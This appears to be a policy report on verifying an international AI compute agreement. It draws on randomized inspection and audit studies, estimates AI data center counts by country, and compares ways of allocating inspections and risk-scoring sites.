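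More citations did not lead to less pollution, because the regulator rarely punished what its inspectors found. A citation without a closure order had little consequence for a plant. For every 100 comparison plants in 2008, the year before the experiment, the regulator made about 122 inspections and found at least one reading over the limit at 34 plants, but it issued only seven or eight closure orders. Even after a reading of more than five times the limit, it left the plant alone in about 70% of its decisions, compared with 85% after a reading within the limit.

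One plant, for example, did nothing after an inspection in September 2008. In January 2009 the regulator ordered it to close, and within 16 days it had installed pollution control equipment. It then ignored two more inspections, but after a second closure order in May it changed its production process within eight days.

The extra visits also went to plants chosen at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than visits to plants the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues think this is the main reason for the weak result. Suppose five plants in 100 pollute badly enough to risk closure. Twenty random visits would reach one of them on average, while a regulator with reasonable suspicions might reach three.

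It is unlikely that officials caused this result by ignoring reports from the extra visits. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment, and the researchers found no sign that these officials treated the two groups differently.

Duflo and colleagues used the experimental results to model how the regulator picks its targets. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this figure is less certain than the measured effect of the extra visits. The regulator chose its targets with poor information about which plants were polluting, and the model implies that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

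A companion experiment made the regulator's information more accurate. Gujarat requires some plants to hire private auditors, and 473 of the 960 plants fell under that rule. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* reports that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors falsified their results, placing many plants just inside the limit. For a random half of the 473 plants, the researchers had the regulator assign the auditor by lottery, pay from a central fund and recheck some of the results. Those auditors' reports were statistically indistinguishable from the truth. 3ie reported that the plants these auditors inspected also had lower pollution concentrations after two years.

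Improving audits therefore had a larger effect than doubling the number of inspections, in the same state and over the same years. The audit reform simultaneously changed how auditors were paid, how they were assigned and how their work was rechecked, so it is unclear which change made them honest. Letting data center operators choose and pay their auditors would be a serious risk for an AI agreement that relied on private auditors.

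### Workplace inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms chosen this way with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

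The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on employment was a gain of 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but much less precise, and the data are compatible with a fall of 8%.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims rather than from the logs firms must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so its recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if it judged its success by the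 number of errors in declarations, because better inspection would uncover more of them.

The study was not quite a true experiment. A U.S. Department of Labor review rates its evidence as moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn firms and had to build a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had selected, and some of these may have ended up in the comparison group. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

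### The federal lottery and predictive models

A larger test came from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) analyzes the same program and reaches a larger estimate. The last row of the table is OSHA's average cost of $3,400 per inspection divided by the number of injuries averted.

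| | Analysis specified in advance | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Year of inspection and the next three | Five years |
| Change in serious injuries | −4% | −9% |
| Serious injuries averted per inspection | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cost to OSHA per injury averted | $4,250 | About $1,400 |

The 4% estimate was not quite statistically significant. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

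The longer period explains little of the gap, since both columns imply about five serious injuries per workplace per year before any reduction. A better explanation is that OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery and never inspected about 20% of the winners, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups. Being chosen reduced injuries by 3%, and dividing that by the 56-point difference in inspection rates gives an effect of about 5%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices in the analysis. An analysis that researchers fix before seeing the results deserves more trust, so federal inspections probably reduced injuries, but the reduction may well have been smaller than 9%.

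Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They trained machine learning models to predict how much an inspection would reduce injuries at each one. Choosing the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), their article for The Regulatory Review, estimates that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and almost $1 billion in social benefits over the decade.

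OSHA had been choosing which workplaces to inspect by their past injury records. These records are a weak guide because a very bad year is often partly bad luck, and injuries tend to fall the next year whether or not an inspector comes. An inspection may also change nothing at a workplace with many injuries.

Nobody has tested these gains by sending inspectors to the sites the models select. The models could also make it hard for a firm to find out why OSHA chose to inspect it, and the researchers acknowledge this concern about transparency and fairness.

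OSHA's lottery made the predictions possible. Because chance decided which workplaces were inspected, the researchers could compare inspected and uninspected workplaces of the same type and learn where visits helped. An inspectorate that sent every team to the sites with the highest risk scores would never find out whether the scores were right. This is a good reason to keep some visits fully random even if, as in Gujarat, each random visit achieves less.

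### Tax audits and third-party records in Denmark

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues describe an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

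The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else had already reported to the authority, such as wages reported by an employer. They found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as self-employment earnings. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more of this self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, where there was little evasion to deter.

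Honesty alone cannot explain the result, because the same people could behave differently with different kinds of income. If an employer reports a salary of 400,000 kroner and the employee declares 300,000, a computer finds the discrepancy without an audit. Detection is close to certain, so even a modest penalty deters. Employers also have little reason to understate wages, because wages reduce their own taxable profit. Self-reported income has no second record, so detection depends on the small chance of an audit.

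In an AI agreement, chip sellers could report their sales, much as employers report wages to a tax authority, through the records that Choussat and Khoja want to collect. Cloud providers' records could help cover how chips are used, which sales records do not show. The inspectorate could then reserve its visits for what no third party reports, just as a tax authority can concentrate its audits on the self-employed.

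The Danish result depends on reports from an independent third party, which AI companies do not always have. A developer that runs its own data centers is like a self-employed taxpayer, because no other company reports its computer use. A cloud provider is a separate company, but its tenant pays it, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, and it may depend on a large tenant's business. A government that wanted to break the agreement could also order both a chipmaker and a developer to misreport, a problem that did not arise with Danish employers and employees. Comparing records also requires that they agree closely when everyone is honest, unlike the figures that states give the OPCW on chemical transfers.

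### How far the results apply to an AI agreement

The experiments cover hundreds or thousands of mostly ordinary businesses and taxpayers, all subject to a state that could punish them. An AI agreement would concern a few large companies and the governments behind them, some with a great deal to gain from cheating, so the percentages should not be applied to it. Workplace inspectors can also help simply by pointing out a hazard, since most employers don't want injuries, whereas a training run above the agreed threshold would be deliberate.

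The lesson from Gujarat about penalties probably applies even more strongly to AI inspections. The regulator there could legally close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it seldom did, and doubling inspections achieved little. An AI inspectorate would have far less power over the United States or China. If members paid for more visits without agreeing on what would follow a violation, they might get more findings but no better compliance.

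The case for targeting is harder to apply to AI facilities. A developer could move a training run to a data center with a low score, whereas a factory cannot easily move its pollution to a site that inspectors ignore, and workplace accidents do not depend on how a regulator scores sites. The threefold and twofold gains from better targeting therefore likely overstate what an AI inspectorate would achieve against a violator who knew how it chose sites.

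The experiments also provide little evidence about deterrence. In the American studies, firms not chosen in the lottery had known that they might be. If the prospect of a visit made every firm more careful, comparing inspected and uninspected firms would miss that benefit. Levine told Congress that the California study did not measure the effect of the threat of inspection on other workplaces. The Danish letters come closer to testing deterrence, because they changed what people expected before any audit took place, and people responded. But a taxpayer who receives a letter about an audit has good reason to expect that a penalty will follow.

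An AI inspectorate could not repeat these studies with violations as the outcome. OSHA's trial had more than 13,000 workplaces, with several injuries a year at each, and its main result was still uncertain. A few hundred data centers with perhaps one violation in a decade would provide too little data to measure an effect. The inspectorate could instead give a random half of its sites extra visits for a year, then count the chips at every site and compare the errors in the two groups' declarations. This would show whether more visits make operators keep better records, but not whether they would stop a government that had decided to cheat.

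## How many AI data centers there are, and how many are in the United States and China

No complete public list of AI data centers exists. The most detailed one comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that identifies sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. By early December 2026 it included 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%).

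Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings under one owner or operator as a single site. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart, but there is no fixed limit. An inspection agreement would need a stricter definition, because the number of sites in a state could determine how many visits it receives. Without one, a company with four buildings on each of three campuses could declare either three sites or twelve.

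### How many sites are missing from the list

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the first version of the list, which covered only 13 sites, all in the United States. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reports 75 sites for August 2026, and its *AI data centers* reports 86 for September.

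| Date | Sites on the list | Share of world AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| August 2026 | 75 | No figure |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

Much of this growth occurred because Epoch AI began with very large American sites and later added smaller and foreign ones. But world capacity was growing too. From September to December the list gained 13 sites, while its share of world capacity rose by only two percentage points.

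Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites but includes smaller ones outside the United States for a more balanced picture. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and expects to miss many that draw less than 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings are also hard to assess from above because they can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

The coverage figure allows a rough estimate of how many sites are unlisted. If 15.7 gigawatts is 46% of the total, the unlisted sites have about 18.4 gigawatts. The five most powerful listed sites account for 4.4 gigawatts, and the other 94 average 120 megawatts each. The table shows how many unlisted sites there would be if each had 120 megawatts or less.

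| Average power of an unlisted site | Unlisted sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|
| 120 megawatts | 150 | 250 |
| 50 megawatts | 370 | 470 |
| 20 megawatts | 920 | 1,020 |

The first row is probably too low, since the unlisted sites should be smaller than the listed ones. The calculation also assumes that listed and unlisted sites have the same computing capacity per megawatt. Older chips do less work per watt, so the true number could be higher if the unlisted sites use them. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage matters even more. If unlisted sites average 50 megawatts, its confidence interval allows for about 80 to 730 of them.

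### How the count depends on the threshold

An agreement would have to set a minimum size for the sites it covers. The sites listed in a copy of Epoch AI's data on the website of Globaia (2026) had a capacity of about 14 million H100-equivalents in September. If they made up 44% of the world's capacity, the world total would have been about 32 million. Dividing that total by a minimum size gives the largest number of sites that could meet it. The last column shows how long a site of the minimum size would take to carry out 10^26 operations if each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

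| Minimum size in H100-equivalents | Largest possible number of sites | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 320 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 8 years |

The true numbers are much lower, because the largest sites hold far more than the minimum. In early December only two listed sites had more than a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, had 1,475,000, and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had 1,019,000. Amazon's New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each had between 769,000 and 818,000. All five sites are in the United States.

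Nobody has a good count of small AI data centers. Only five sites in the September data appear to have a planned size below 50,000 H100-equivalents, but this reflects Epoch AI's priorities more than the rarity of such sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, but it counted computer systems rather than buildings, and some of the systems are old.

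A minimum capacity of about 8,000 H100-equivalents would cover every site that could complete a run of 10^26 operations by itself within a year. For runs completed within three months, the minimum would be about 32,000. Neither figure accounts for a run that a developer splits among several sites.

A fixed minimum would also cover more sites every year. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If construction follows the schedules in the September data, total capacity at the listed sites will grow from 14 million to 43 million H100-equivalents within a year. Some of that construction will probably be delayed, but even half of the planned growth would double the capacity at these sites.

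Counts of all data centers, not just those for AI, are far higher. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a report by the insurer Allianz Trade that puts the number of operational data centers in the United States at 5,427, or 45% of the world total, which implies about 12,000 worldwide. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in China in 2023, but only 60 intelligent computing centers, the Chinese term for facilities that specialize in AI. An inspectorate that covered all data centers worldwide and matched the OPCW's 4% inspection rate would need to make about 480 visits a year, most of them probably to buildings with few or no accelerators.

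### Frontier developers

Developers are much easier to count than data centers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires large developers to register with the state, which may eventually produce an official count of them.

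For now, the best guide is the list of leading developers whose compute use Epoch AI estimates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five very likely meet both tests. Epoch AI has also studied the finances of six leading Chinese AI companies, but it is less clear how many of them have passed 10^26 operations. A working list for an international agreement would therefore include about a dozen companies.

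Inspecting only a dozen frontier developers would be manageable but would miss the chips that other companies use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used part of the rest. The remainder was available to companies that no list of frontier developers would include, and any of them could rent chips to someone planning a threshold run.

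### Shares by country and owner

Epoch AI estimates national shares from customs records and data on domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share was still rising in the first half of 2026, when it reached 78% of new capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at 5%. If these figures are comparable, the rest of the world has about 13%.

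China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, nearly twice its share of computing capacity, because its chips are slower on average. An agreement that divided visits by chip count would therefore send almost twice as many to China as one that divided them by capacity.

Smuggling makes China's total AI compute uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With about 1.3 million from other sources, China's total at the end of 2025 would be between 1.6 and 2.9 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

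Ownership of AI computing capacity is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that these American companies often build abroad, whereas most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

A treaty that covered only American and Chinese territory would leave out large sites in other countries, including some that American companies use or plan to operate. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has about 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a site in Norway, equal to roughly 51,000 H100s. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Malaysia has one of the most powerful sites on Epoch AI's list, DayOne Nusajaya,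 with 473 megawatts for computing equipment. That is more than twice the highest current figure for a Chinese site in Epoch AI's recent work on Huawei.

### What Huawei's Horinger site says about China

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on Chinese sites. It used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the ratio to about 5.5%.

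Horinger is nevertheless among the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center regions, examined the leading candidates in depth, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it. One is another Huawei site, at Wuhu. The other is a campus in Ulanqab with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance may own and use, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The campus could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about half the present size of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

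If no Chinese site is much larger than these three, the rest of China's chips must be spread over many smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that China had approximately 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the three sites hold 300,000 of them, the other 1.7 million would fill at least 21 sites the size of Horinger. If China instead has 10% of the September world total, or 3.2 million, the remainder would fill at least 36. Including the three known sites, China would then have at least 24 to 39 AI data centers, and probably more, since many must be smaller than Horinger. This estimate would be too high if the search missed a very large site or if many of the chips are in storage.

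Horinger is small by American standards, but at the rate assumed earlier, its 81,000 H100-equivalents could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days.

Horinger also shows how quickly a declaration can go out of date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus had 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August, and projects 104,000 by late December. By August, a declaration made in March would have shown only about a quarter of the site's capacity. One of the campus's three zones seems to have too little cooling for powerful AI chips, which inspectors could confirm by walking through the buildings. They could also count the chips in operation, thought to number roughly 113,000. That would narrow the current estimate, whose upper end is four times its lower end.

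### The chemical weapons formulas applied to AI

The CWC limits the number of inspections each state can receive in a year to three plus 5% of its declared sites. If an AI agreement used the same limit, a country with 40 AI data centers could receive at most five inspections a year, so each site would be inspected, on average, at most once every eight years.

The OPCW's geographical points would have a similar effect. A country with 40 sites would get 4.2 points, only about 2.8 times the 1.5 points that a country with one site would get.

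The table applies both formulas to an invented but plausible set of 200 sites, with 100 in the United States, 40 in China, and three in each of 20 other countries. The capacity shares follow Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Sites | Share of capacity | Maximum visits per year | Shortest average interval | Share of geographical points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 72% | 8 | 12.5 years | 13% |
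| China | 40 | 10% | 5 | 8 years | 9% |
| 20 other countries | 60 | 18% | 60 | 1 year | 79% |

If every country received its maximum number of visits, 60 of the 73 visits a year (82%) would go to countries that hold 18% of the capacity. The United States and China could operate most of the world's AI chips but together receive only 13 visits a year.

The OPCW's lottery also awards technical points for relevance, but these would increase the American share of draws only a little. If each site's score were its capacity in thousands of H100-equivalents and all sites were in one pool, that share would rise from 13% to about 19%.

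AI capacity is so concentrated that rules meant to spread the burden of inspections would direct inspectors away from most of the places where a threshold training run could happen.

### Three ways to divide the visits

Negotiators could give the two powers equal quotas, divide visits in proportion to computing capacity, or have inspectors visit every large site. The next table compares these rules for a budget of 100 visits a year in the same invented world, with a total of 32 million H100-equivalents. The equal quotas are 40 visits for each power and 20 for everyone else. Under the last rule, inspectors visit each site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents twice a year. The example assumes 50 such sites: 40 in the United States, three in China and seven elsewhere. Only the Chinese number has much evidence behind it, and it includes Horinger, which should pass 100,000 H100-equivalents in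 late December.

| Rule | Visits to the United States | Visits to China | Visits elsewhere | US visits per million H100-equivalents | Chinese visits per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC limit, at its maximum | 8 | 5 | 60 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal quotas | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
| In proportion to capacity | 72 | 10 | 18 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Every large site twice | 80 | 6 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

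Equal inspection quotas would be the easiest to negotiate. The INF Treaty and New START both used them, and they let each government tell its public that it had conceded no more than the other. Equal quotas worked in those treaties partly because the two arsenals were of similar size. For AI data centers, they would mean that inspectors visited each Chinese site once a year on average and each American site once every two and a half years. China could fairly complain that it was receiving seven times as many visits per unit of capacity, while learning less about the much larger American industry than the United States learned about China's.

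Allocating visits in proportion to capacity would correct that imbalance, but the two sides would first have to agree on how much capacity each has. A government could argue for counting chips or operations, whichever suited it. The rule would also give governments a reason to hide chips. If China declared 2 million of 3.2 million H100-equivalents, it would receive six or seven visits instead of ten, and none of them would be to the hidden chips.

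A rule that covers every site above a minimum size applies equally in the United States and China. It needs no agreement on national shares, and the number of visits rises automatically when a country builds more. The minimum size is hard to choose. If it is 750,000 H100-equivalents, all five listed sites that qualify are American. Lowering it to 100,000 would probably bring in three Chinese sites by the end of 2026, but most of China's capacity would still be in smaller sites. A developer could also deliberately keep a site just below the minimum.

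The third rule is probably the best starting point, provided that the inspectorate also keeps some visits for smaller sites. Equal quotas could then apply only to a few extra visits. For example, each power might have the right to request five a year at declared sites of its choice in the other country. That would preserve some formal equality without dividing the whole budget equally.

Any rule that allocates visits by capacity would put a heavy burden on the United States. It would receive 72 to 80 visits a year, which is more than one a week and about four times both the number New START allowed and the CWC's maximum of 20 for ordinary plants in one state. A few companies would bear most of this burden. If visits were allocated by ownership, the five hyperscalers would receive about 71 of the 100 visits, or about 14 each, a little more than one a month. That seems tolerable for companies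 of their size, but a visit that stopped work at a large site could be expensive.

### Objections and replies

Governments may object that so many visits would infringe their sovereignty. The principle is not new, since the United States and China already accept international inspectors at private chemical plants, and a state that joins an agreement consents to its terms. But a chemical plant usually gets one short visit in decades, and it doesn't store other people's data. Data centers that also do military or intelligence work would be the hardest case. Negotiators could exclude those buildings, but that would leave a loophole large enough for a threshold run. Alternatively, they could require operators to keep secret work separate from large numbers of accelerators.

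Reciprocity is also likely to cause a dispute. In the example with large sites, the United States receives 13 times as many visits as China. American officials could answer their critics by pointing out that the visits reassure China, which would otherwise have little reason to keep its side of the agreement. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the main American worry, which would probably be sites and chips that China had not declared. Six visits a year to known sites would do little about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The United States might therefore accept the imbalance only in return for stronger rights to investigate undeclared sites.

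Companies would worry about trade secrets. Google and Amazon use chips they designed themselves, the TPU and Trainium, and an inspector could learn something from how the chips are arranged and connected. Inspectors who only count accelerators do not need to see code or trained models, and operators could cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors employed by an international body, as the OPCW's are, would also be less threatening than a rival government's officials. These safeguards would protect less if inspectors had to check for threshold runs, because they would need some record of what the chips had been doing.

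Other governments could ask why the United States and China should set the rules for a technology that affects everyone. Countries that host large data centers have the stronger practical claim to a say, since inspectors cannot enter a site in Malaysia or Norway without the host's permission. There is a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Western Europe through agreements with the host countries. An AI agreement would need similar consent from every country with a large site, because developers could otherwise move their training runs to a country that had refused.

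Countries with no large data centers have less bargaining power, but they would still bear some of the consequences if the agreement failed. They could join as full members, supply inspectors and see the results. The United States and China might resist, because a larger membership would make the rules harder to change and could renew demands to spread visits evenly among states. As a compromise, all members could have a say over the budget and the reports, while the treaty itself would require that visits be allocated to sites by capacity.

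## Choosing AI sites by risk, and finding undeclared ones

Even if inspectors visited every large AI data center, they would still have to choose which smaller ones to visit and look for clusters that no state had declared. For both tasks, they need evidence they can collect without entering a building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of evidence that a government can gather without the suspected state's permission, and a way to evade each. The table draws on that list and adds declarations, suppliers' records and national intelligence.

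| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds it | How it errs | How a violator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and power | The state's own count | Operators and governments | Goes out of date as a site grows | Declare too little |
| Grid connections and metered electricity | Power reaching a site | Utilities and grid operators | Includes power for other uses | Generate power on site, or build inside a power plant |
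| Cooling equipment | The most heat a site can remove | Anyone who buys satellite images | Analysts misidentify equipment, or the halls are half empty | Install cooling indoors |
| Heat seen from above | Heat a site gives off now | Satellite and drone operators | Factories are hot too | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought or imported chips | Chipmakers and customs agencies | Resale breaks the trail | Smuggle chips, or use older or domestic ones |
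| Specialized suppliers' orders | Purchases of switches, chillers and transformers | Supplier companies | Most customers are innocent | Split orders among intermediaries |
| Payments | Large purchases of AI hardware | Banks and financial regulators | Ordinary investment looks the same | Pay through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What employees, contractors and neighbors know | The individuals | Mistakes and grudges | Employ a few vetted people and watch them |
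| Intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports, stolen files | National agencies | Other governments cannot easily check it | Plant false leads |

Electricity records are a good starting point because a large cluster cannot run without power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares the power use of a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. It adds that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because the data are less sensitive. But power readings are a coarse measure of computing, and Wasil and colleagues expect them to catch only large violations.

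Chip sales records can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be 0.5% of the world total, so the records would have to be at least that accurate to reveal it.

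A whistleblower can reveal the address of an undeclared site, and governments can reward people for such information. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, and the three people who had exposed it later received a total of $83 million. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government could also vet a small team and keep it under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues warn that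 automation may reduce the number of people a project needs.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Epoch AI has the most developed public method for estimating a site's capacity from above. Its analysts first look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then work from the cooling to the chips:

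1. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure their size.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, gives the cooling capacity of each unit.
3. They multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment. This gives the power available for computing.
4. They infer the likely chip type from what the owner has been buying, and divide the computing power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

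At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit for the building implied about 212.

The method is usually less exact than that. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI could check its estimates against another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the comparison figures, so errors at new sites may be larger than the comparison suggests.

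Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a perfect estimate would show only the most computing a site can support, not how much it is doing or whether it is training a model.

### An illustrative risk score

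An inspectorate could combine such evidence in a score, as the OPCW does with A15 for chemical plants. The following formula is only an example, since no record of violations exists from which to set its values:

Score = C × H × N × G × T

| Factor | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Capacity | Declared H100-equivalents divided by 8,000, which is roughly the number of 10^26-operation runs the site could complete in a year |
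| H | Chip type | 1 for chips suited to training; 0.5 for chips designed mainly for inference |
| N | Networking | 1 if one fast network connects all the chips; 0.4 if the operator has divided them into small groups |
| G | Power gap | 3 if measured power is more than 1.4 times declared power; otherwise 1 |
| T | Time | 1 plus the number of years since the last visit, up to 4 |

The next table applies the formula to four invented sites. The last column shows how the inspectorate would divide its visits if it followed the score exactly.

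| Site | H100-equivalents | C | H | N | G | T | Score | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 80,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 45% |
| C | 80,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3% |
| D | 16,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2% |

Site B has a fifth of site A's capacity but nearly the same score, mainly because it draws more power than its declaration explains.

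**An operator could lower its score by lying.** Site A's operator could falsely declare a divided network, which would cut the score from 100 to 40. If it also falsely described its chips as inference chips, the score would fall to 20. Satellite images cannot reveal either lie. Site B's operator could falsely attribute the extra power to ordinary servers, which would remove the gap and lower the score from 90 to 30. If it actually had 160,000 H100-equivalents and corrected its declaration, the score would fall only to 60.

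The inspectorate can make these lies less useful by applying the lower values of H and N only after inspectors have confirmed them on site. Seals on the network equipment would show whether anyone had rewired it since. Dividing a site on paper would not help the operator, because four sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the same total score as one of 400,000.

A developer could move a run to a site with a low score, whatever formula is used. Site D could complete a run of 10^26 operations in six months while receiving 2% of the visits. This is the main reason to choose some visits at random. If an inspectorate made 100 visits a year to 200 sites and chose the sites for 20 of those visits at random, every site would have about a 10% chance of a random visit each year. That would be just enough to deter a violation if the penalty were nine times the gain and inspectors always recognized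 a violation, even when the run had already ended.

Random visits also test the score. If inspectors made 100 random visits over five years and found no false declarations, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of declarations were false, assuming inspectors can recognize a false one.

### False alarms in the search for hidden clusters

Undeclared clusters have no score, so the inspectorate has to search for them among ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. With the newer Nvidia B200, 10 megawatts could power about 5,700 chips, which would finish in about 200 days.

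Suppose 2,000 buildings look suspicious and ten of them, or one in 200, hide a cluster. An indicator with 90% sensitivity would flag nine of the ten. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 100 of the 1,990 buildings without a cluster. Only about one in 12 flagged buildings would hide a cluster, because buildings without one are so much more common. The table shows how a second indicator or concealment would change these results.

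| Evidence | Clusters flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 9 | 100 | 8% |
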